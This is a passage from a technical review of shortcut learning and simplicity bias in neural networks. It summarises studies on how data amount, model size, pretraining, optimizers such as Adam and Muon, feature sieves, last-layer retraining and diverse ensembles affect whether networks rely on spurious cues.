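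γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2,

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorizing. K_M and K_G are the complexities of memorizing and generalizing.

This formula predicted how close the transformers were to each strategy, with correlations of 0.98 or more in three kinds of task. It also predicts a smooth crossover between strategies, because the evidence for the more accurate one grows more slowly than the number of training steps. With a moderate number of urns, transformers generalized first and memorized later, so longer training led to a complex solution that fails on new tasks. However, the researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the transformers' behaviour, and β sets how strongly complexity counts. Marty and colleagues fitted no such constants.

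### Where more data does not help

The digits experiment used small images, fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and features that a researcher can shuffle separately. Marty and colleagues kept the experiment small because each estimate of model cost requires training many networks from scratch. They acknowledge that real features are often only partly predictive and hard to separate.

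Paren tested a wider range of predictivity and availability using parity features. One feature had 8 bits and matched the label 85% of the time, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and matched it 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, both transformers and fully connected networks always used the more predictive feature, provided the transformers trained for longer on larger datasets.

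They did less well when five weak parities competed with one perfect parity. Paren gave the networks new examples at every step for 100,000 steps. The fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse than with 8,000 repeated examples. With unlimited data the perfect feature has the lowest total cost, so the theory predicts that a network will use it. The theory doesn't consider whether training can find the lowest-cost model in the time available. This also matters in the fixed-budget experiments, where more data slowed transformers down.

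The 95% feature studied by Shah and colleagues provides another check on the theory. It was uninformative in 10% of examples, and its value showed which ones. Switching to a slab feature would therefore save 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. The networks didn't switch, which fits the theory only if the slab rule takes at least 4,000 more bits to state. It would if a network given only slabs did no better than guessing on roughly its first 4,000 examples, which a researcher could test.

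Larger datasets often come from more sources, which can change the shortcuts they contain. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. Although they tested on both hospitals, the added data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons. The share rose to 51% when they kept the total number of images fixed. Diseases were more common at some hospitals than others, so recognizing the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose in the groups where this shortcut was right and fell in those where it was wrong.

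This network did use cues to its environment, but that does not confirm the prediction about complex cues, because adding the second hospital introduced a simple shortcut. Networks trained to detect disease could often distinguish the hospitals perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data, so the cue was easy to learn.

### Larger models

The theory has no separate term for a network's size, although size could change how hard each feature is to learn. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave rare groups more weight in the loss, so that all four groups of Waterbirds or CelebA counted equally, and found that larger models relied more on shortcuts. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on random features computed from a fixed, pretrained network.

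| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error, small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The average error fell as the models grew. The large models fitted every training example, including the exceptions to the shortcut, but got many new exceptions wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions to the shortcut, and because they carry extra weight in the loss, it has to learn the core feature. A large model can fit all the training data with either feature and tends towards the one that requires less memorizing. On Waterbirds, a model that uses the background must memorize 240 exceptions. If its best rule for recognizing the birds would get more than 240 training images wrong, using the background requires less memorizing.

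In simulations, increasing model size hurt performance only when the majority groups were large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the core feature. With equal groups, larger models did better. Balancing the groups by discarding majority examples also worked on the real data, where a large model trained on the remaining images, under 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of them. This fits the description-length theory, because the shortcut no longer predicts the label when the groups are balanced.

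The harm from model size depends on giving rare groups extra weight in training. Without that weighting, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training more widely and found that larger models never did worse on the worst group. Among models trained from scratch, worst-group performance stayed about the same as size increased. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on a language inference task, but not on CelebA.

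LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally improved worst-group accuracy only if the researchers also balanced the classes in a way that suited the dataset. In Waterbirds, for example, discarding landbirds until the classes were equal left only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water and lowered worst-group accuracy. The early finding that larger models rely more on shortcuts therefore holds for particular training methods, and pretraining can reverse it.

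### Pretraining

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to encode complex features, because the network already contains part of what it needs to compute them. If pretraining cut the robust model in the invented example from 2,000 to 500 bits, that model would overtake the shortcut at 1,200 examples instead of 7,200. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed to encode unreliable cues. If the all-cues model also fell from 20,000 to 5,000 bits, it would take over at 90,000 examples instead of 360,000.

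The evidence from images is mostly against a general benefit from pretraining. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) tinted ImageNet pictures so that the tint correlated with the class in training but not in the test. They compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on the training distribution. The pretrained networks had almost no advantage when the tint no longer correlated with the class, but they had a clear advantage on upside-down pictures and on tints that never appeared in training.

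A proof for logistic regression shows that when the training loss has a minimum, the training data alone determine how the model treats inputs like those in the training set. The starting weights affect only how it treats unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, fine-tuning a pretrained network on 64 images chosen to remove the link between hair colour and gender gave more robust results than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA.

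The tint result is consistent with the description-length formula. A tint that correlates with the class takes few bits to use, and it improves a network's predictions unless the network already recognizes every object perfectly. This remains true when recognizing objects takes fewer bits.

Results from language models are more favourable. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa began to prefer linguistic features over surface ones only after pretraining on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that pretraining a model to fill in missing words protects it against spurious cues from individual words. Its analysis assumes that the robust feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model that has learned it gains nothing from the spurious one.

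## Training networks to use more complex features

Researchers have tried many ways to make networks use a complex, reliable feature instead of a simple shortcut. Some methods change the training examples, the optimizer, the network's internal features or its last layer, and others train several models and choose among them. Many of these methods raise accuracy where the shortcut fails, but most use some information about the shortcut, if only to tune their settings. Fourier features, learned activation functions and the sensitivity penalty address a different problem, in which the target is complex but there is no competing shortcut.

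### Worst-group accuracy and group labels

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Computing it requires group labels, which record each image's class and shortcut value. A method may use group labels to train the network, to choose its settings, or only for the final test.

Using group labels to tune a model can raise its worst-group accuracy, even if training doesn't use them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report 46.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA for ordinary training without any group labels. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.6% for ordinary training when the model kept was the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The two set-ups may differ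 in other ways, but a method that uses group labels for tuning should be compared with a baseline tuned the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this field tune with group labels, including those that train without them.

### Repeating examples that are learned late

If a network learns simple features first, the examples it learns late may need complex features. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the late-learned examples when fine-tuning language models on mathematics problems.

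1. Train a small, cheap language model on the data for a third of an epoch, recording its loss on every example at five points.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters by how their losses changed.
3. Add a second copy of the cluster with the higher average loss, about 38% of the data.
4. Fine-tune the larger model on the result.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns are controls that repeat the same number of examples, chosen differently.

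| Model | Ordinary data | Late examples repeated | Random examples repeated | Early examples repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Phi-2 | 56.5% | 58.0% | not reported | not reported |

The controls show that the gain does not come from longer training alone. Adding versions of the late examples rephrased by a language model worked less well than adding copies, and Qwen and Phi-2 scored slightly lower than with ordinary training. Llama did best with both copies and rephrased versions, at 31.9%, but Qwen did better with copies alone.

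The proposed mechanism comes from a simplified attention model that learns one feature at a time. It learns a feature of strength λ after a time proportional to 1/λ². Suppose a feature's strength is proportional to the share of examples that contain it. If a cluster makes up 38% of the data, repeating each of its examples once raises its share to 55%, which halves the learning time for a feature found only there. The other cluster's share falls from 62% to 45%, so features found only in that cluster take nearly twice as long to learn, and the learning times move closer together. Gangavarapu and colleagues proved a similar effect for sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that computes each gradient at weights shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. For repeated examples, they rely on simulations.

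The procedure needs no group labels. But the benchmarks contain no identified shortcut, so a higher score does not show that a model stopped using one. The researchers also picked each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on the same benchmarks. A network can also learn an example late for reasons other than complexity. Arpit and colleagues found that networks fit randomly labelled examples last, so on noisy data this method would repeat the mislabelled examples.

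### When imbalance helps

A common remedy for a shortcut is to balance the groups so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes a task where balancing is the worst choice. The input is five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers with 30 random starts per setting and tested them on sequences where the shortcut is always wrong. The table shows the share of runs that reached 100% on this test at some point.

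| Training examples where the shortcut holds | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two heads each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the success of the larger model to shortcut saturation. As in gradient starvation, the examples that fit a learned shortcut produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions drive further learning. If the network is 90% confident in the shortcut, an exception produces a gradient nine times as large as an ordinary example does. At the end of training, the measured ratio was about 17 in the two-layer model and about 1 with balanced data. The one-layer model had a ratio of about 9 but kept using the shortcut, so strong gradients from the exceptions are not enough to move a model off it. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

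Another possible explanation would limit how widely the result applies. The largest number is one of the five being added, so its parity is part of the answer, and the shortcut fails exactly when the other four numbers have an odd sum. A network that learns the shortcut has therefore learned part of the true rule, while a network trained on balanced data faces a parity problem with no easy part to start from. Balancing the groups did help on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, and a lake is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird.

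Results from a variant that uses remainders after division by three are consistent with either account. In this variant, the shortcut is the first number's remainder, which matches the correct answer a third of the time by chance. The two-layer model succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right in 15% of examples and in 90% of runs when it was right in half of them, but it never succeeded when the shortcut was right in a third of them.

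With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs at the 90% setting reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut. Knowing when to stop training therefore requires test sequences on which the shortcut fails.

### Adam and stochastic gradient descent

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a feature with a weak gradient is learned more slowly. Adam divides the running average of a weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally.

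Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the choice of optimizer can change the learned function. Their data is a smoother version of the slabs that Shah and colleagues used. The negative class is one cluster, and the positive class is two, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. Gradient descent turns every unit towards the horizontal feature and learns a straight boundary. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, turns some units diagonally and learns a bent boundary closer to the best one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed outgoing weights. Their experiments kept the outgoing weights fixed but used limited data and the logistic loss. Adam's boundary was again more bent than gradient descent's, but its test accuracy was less than one percentage point higher.

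The difference was larger where a shortcut failed. On handwritten digits with a coloured patch, when the patch colours were reversed at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and 86% with Adam. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to say how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as signs of a contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the shortcut is to rely on the mention of a demographic group.

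| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

The paper calls these gains significant, but on the two image datasets they are smaller than the spread between runs. The researchers also tried four combinations of settings for Adam and only one for SGD. The gains on text are large, but SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also 11 points lower, so it may simply have trained the language model poorly. Changing the optimizer doesn't require group labels, but the researchers used group labels to select every model in the table.

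### Muon and the cost of a weaker bias

Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, goes further in the same direction. It treats the update to a weight matrix as a sum of patterns with different strengths and sets all the strengths to one. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study how this affects learning in stages. In a two-layer linear network trained with a simplified Muon, both weights in a mode grow at a constant speed, so their product grows as t² and reaches its target s at time √s. In the earlier example, the mode of strength 1 is now complete first, at time 1, and the mode of strength 4 at time 2.

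Whether changing the optimizer helps depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicates the digit. Both the digit's shape and the pixel predict the label perfectly. At the standard brightness, networks trained with SGD relied more on the shape, and those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, this reversed, and Muon did better on digits without the pixel. The pixel is the simpler feature by linear decodability, but networks trained with SGD still relied more on the shape when the pixel was faint. SGD's bias here is towards the stronger feature, which is closer to a bias towards availability than towards simplicity. Adam could also do worse than SGD in this test, so the advantage Vasudeva and colleagues found is not general.

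A weaker bias can also stop a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment with linear networks, the same simple mapping connected each of seven kinds of input to each of seven kinds of output, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with SGD learned the shared mapping and got the other 35 pairs right. The network trained with the simplified Muon fitted the 14 pairs equally well but memorized them separately.

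A small transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 gave a similar result. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but when trained with Muon or Adam it could not. This shows that losing the bias can hurt, but it doesn't show how often that happens. SGD also failed when the model was trained with cross-entropy loss or given layer normalization or fully connected layers, which most transformers have.

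### Erasing what the early layers can predict

Another approach removes easy features from inside the network without changing the data or optimizer. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps.

1. Train the auxiliary network to predict the label from that layer's signals, without letting it alter the main network. Meanwhile, train the main network as usual.
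2. At regular intervals, freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it until its prediction is the same for every class.

For n classes, the loss in the second step is −(1/n) Σ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that the auxiliary network assigns to class i. The loss is smallest when every qᵢ is 1/n, meaning the auxiliary network can no longer distinguish the classes. The later layers then have to use other features. The auxiliary network's position and depth determine how complex a feature it can find and erase.

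On BAR, a set of photographs of human actions whose usual backgrounds change in the test images, the sieve raised accuracy from 35.3% to 65.8% with settings chosen on ordinary training images. With settings chosen on images with changed backgrounds, the sieve reached 72.1% and ordinary training reached 51.9%. On CelebA, the sieve raised accuracy on the images that contradict the shortcut from 52.5% to 88.0%. The paper says the method needs no knowledge of the shortcut, but its settings for CelebA were chosen by the average accuracy over hair-and-gender groups, which requires group labels.

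The sieve works less well when the complex feature is much harder to learn. On digits joined to photographs, with settings chosen to favour the photograph, it suppressed the digit, but the network still mostly failed to learn the photograph. Accuracy with the digits shuffled was only 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. The sieve can also erase the feature the network is meant to use, since that feature may be the easy one.

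### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. If a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, replacing only the last layer should correct the weighting. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed. They fit a new last layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

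The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight during training to whichever group is doing worst.

| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last layer retrained | Validation set, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
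| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer roughly matches a method that needs group labels for the whole training set. Retraining lowers average accuracy by 1 to 5 points when the groups are weighted by their shares of the training data, because the shortcut is informative on data with those proportions.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers supply. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can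 improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Ignored by the output, present inside

The success of last-layer retraining doesn't contradict the complete invariance that Shah and colleagues found, because their shuffling test measures only the network's output. Suppose the last layer computes 10s + 0.01c, where the shortcut s and the core feature c are each 1 or −1. Changing c moves the output by only 0.02 and never changes the predicted class, but a new last layer with weight 0 on s and 1 on c would classify by c alone.

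Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a digit on top and another digit, an item of clothing or a photograph below. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as expected if the network relied entirely on the shortcut. A new last layer could still classify the lower image well if it was a digit or clothing, but less well if it was a photograph. When the top digit matched the label only 95% or 99% of the time, the new layer classified all three kinds of lower image almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. Shah and colleagues had used the hardest of these combinations, a perfect shortcut with a photograph below.

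How much of the core feature a network retains also depends on its architecture and optimizer. Using a ResNet-18 and images with a 95% shortcut, Vasudeva and colleagues recovered the core feature, the photograph, with 71.0% worst-group accuracy after training with SGD and 84.7% after Adam. With a deeper ResNet-34 and a 99% shortcut, accuracy after SGD was only 47.6%. In such cases the core feature is partly missing from the network, and reweighting cannot restore it.

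Pretraining may explain why the method does so well on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds. It scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned its bird features before fine-tuning. The networks trained on joined images started from random weights, so they had no pretrained features.

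### Training several different models

Ordinary ensembles fail when every member learns the same shortcut. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) instead train a set of models together and penalize them for having similar input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its output changes with each input. For two inputs, a model that uses only the first has gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only the second has (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 0, whereas for two copies of the first model it is 1. The penalty therefore pushes the models towards different features, even if all of them fit the training data.

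In Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison, this method scored 64.4% on BAR without using images with changed backgrounds, while ordinary training scored 35.3%, but the method used a larger network. Training a diverse set of models makes it more likely that one of them uses the core feature, but someone still has to identify that model. Teney and colleagues stress that this requires information other than more examples from the same distribution.

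A training objective may be a poor guide to which model to choose. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that adapt to unlabelled test images by making their own predictions more confident. They ran one such method on blurred photographs with five random seeds. The final values of the objective, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest value had the second-worst accuracy. They then adapted several copies of the network, made them differ from one another and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Averaging removes the need to choose one model, but the averaged predictions can still rely on a shortcut that most of the copies share.

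### What the training data cannot decide

Suppose every training image shows either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. One client wants a digit reader and another wants a vehicle classifier, and both supply the same images with the same labels. A training procedure that uses only this data can't distinguish between the clients, yet they want opposite answers for a zero above a truck. A network that is right on 80% of such mismatched images for one client is right on 20% for the other. A new optimizer or a feature sieve can change the split, but the two accuracies always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other.

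Validation images from the same source can't show which rule is correct, since both rules score 100% on them. We could tell from one correctly labelled picture of a zero above a truck, from data in a new environment where digits and vehicles are paired differently, or from a person telling us which half of the image matters.

Tiwari and Shenoy showed this with coloured digits whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. They changed only the validation set used to choose the sieve's settings. When colours were random in the validation set, the network learned shape and scored 99.5% on test images with random colours. When shapes were random instead, it learned colour and scored 99.6% on test images with random shapes.

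Methods that don't use such information rely on an assumption instead. The sieve is built on the assumption that features the early layers can predict may be unreliable. On BAR, those features are often the background, so the sieve improved accuracy without any training examples with changed backgrounds. The same assumption would do harm if the task were to classify backgrounds.

The problem is milder when the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. A core feature that is always right then predicts the labels better than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, so a network that learns the core feature can achieve higher accuracy on ordinary held-out data. But sometimes the shortcut is more predictive than the intended feature. In the Colored MNIST experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so choosing the model with the best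 held-out accuracy would have favoured a model that relied on colour.
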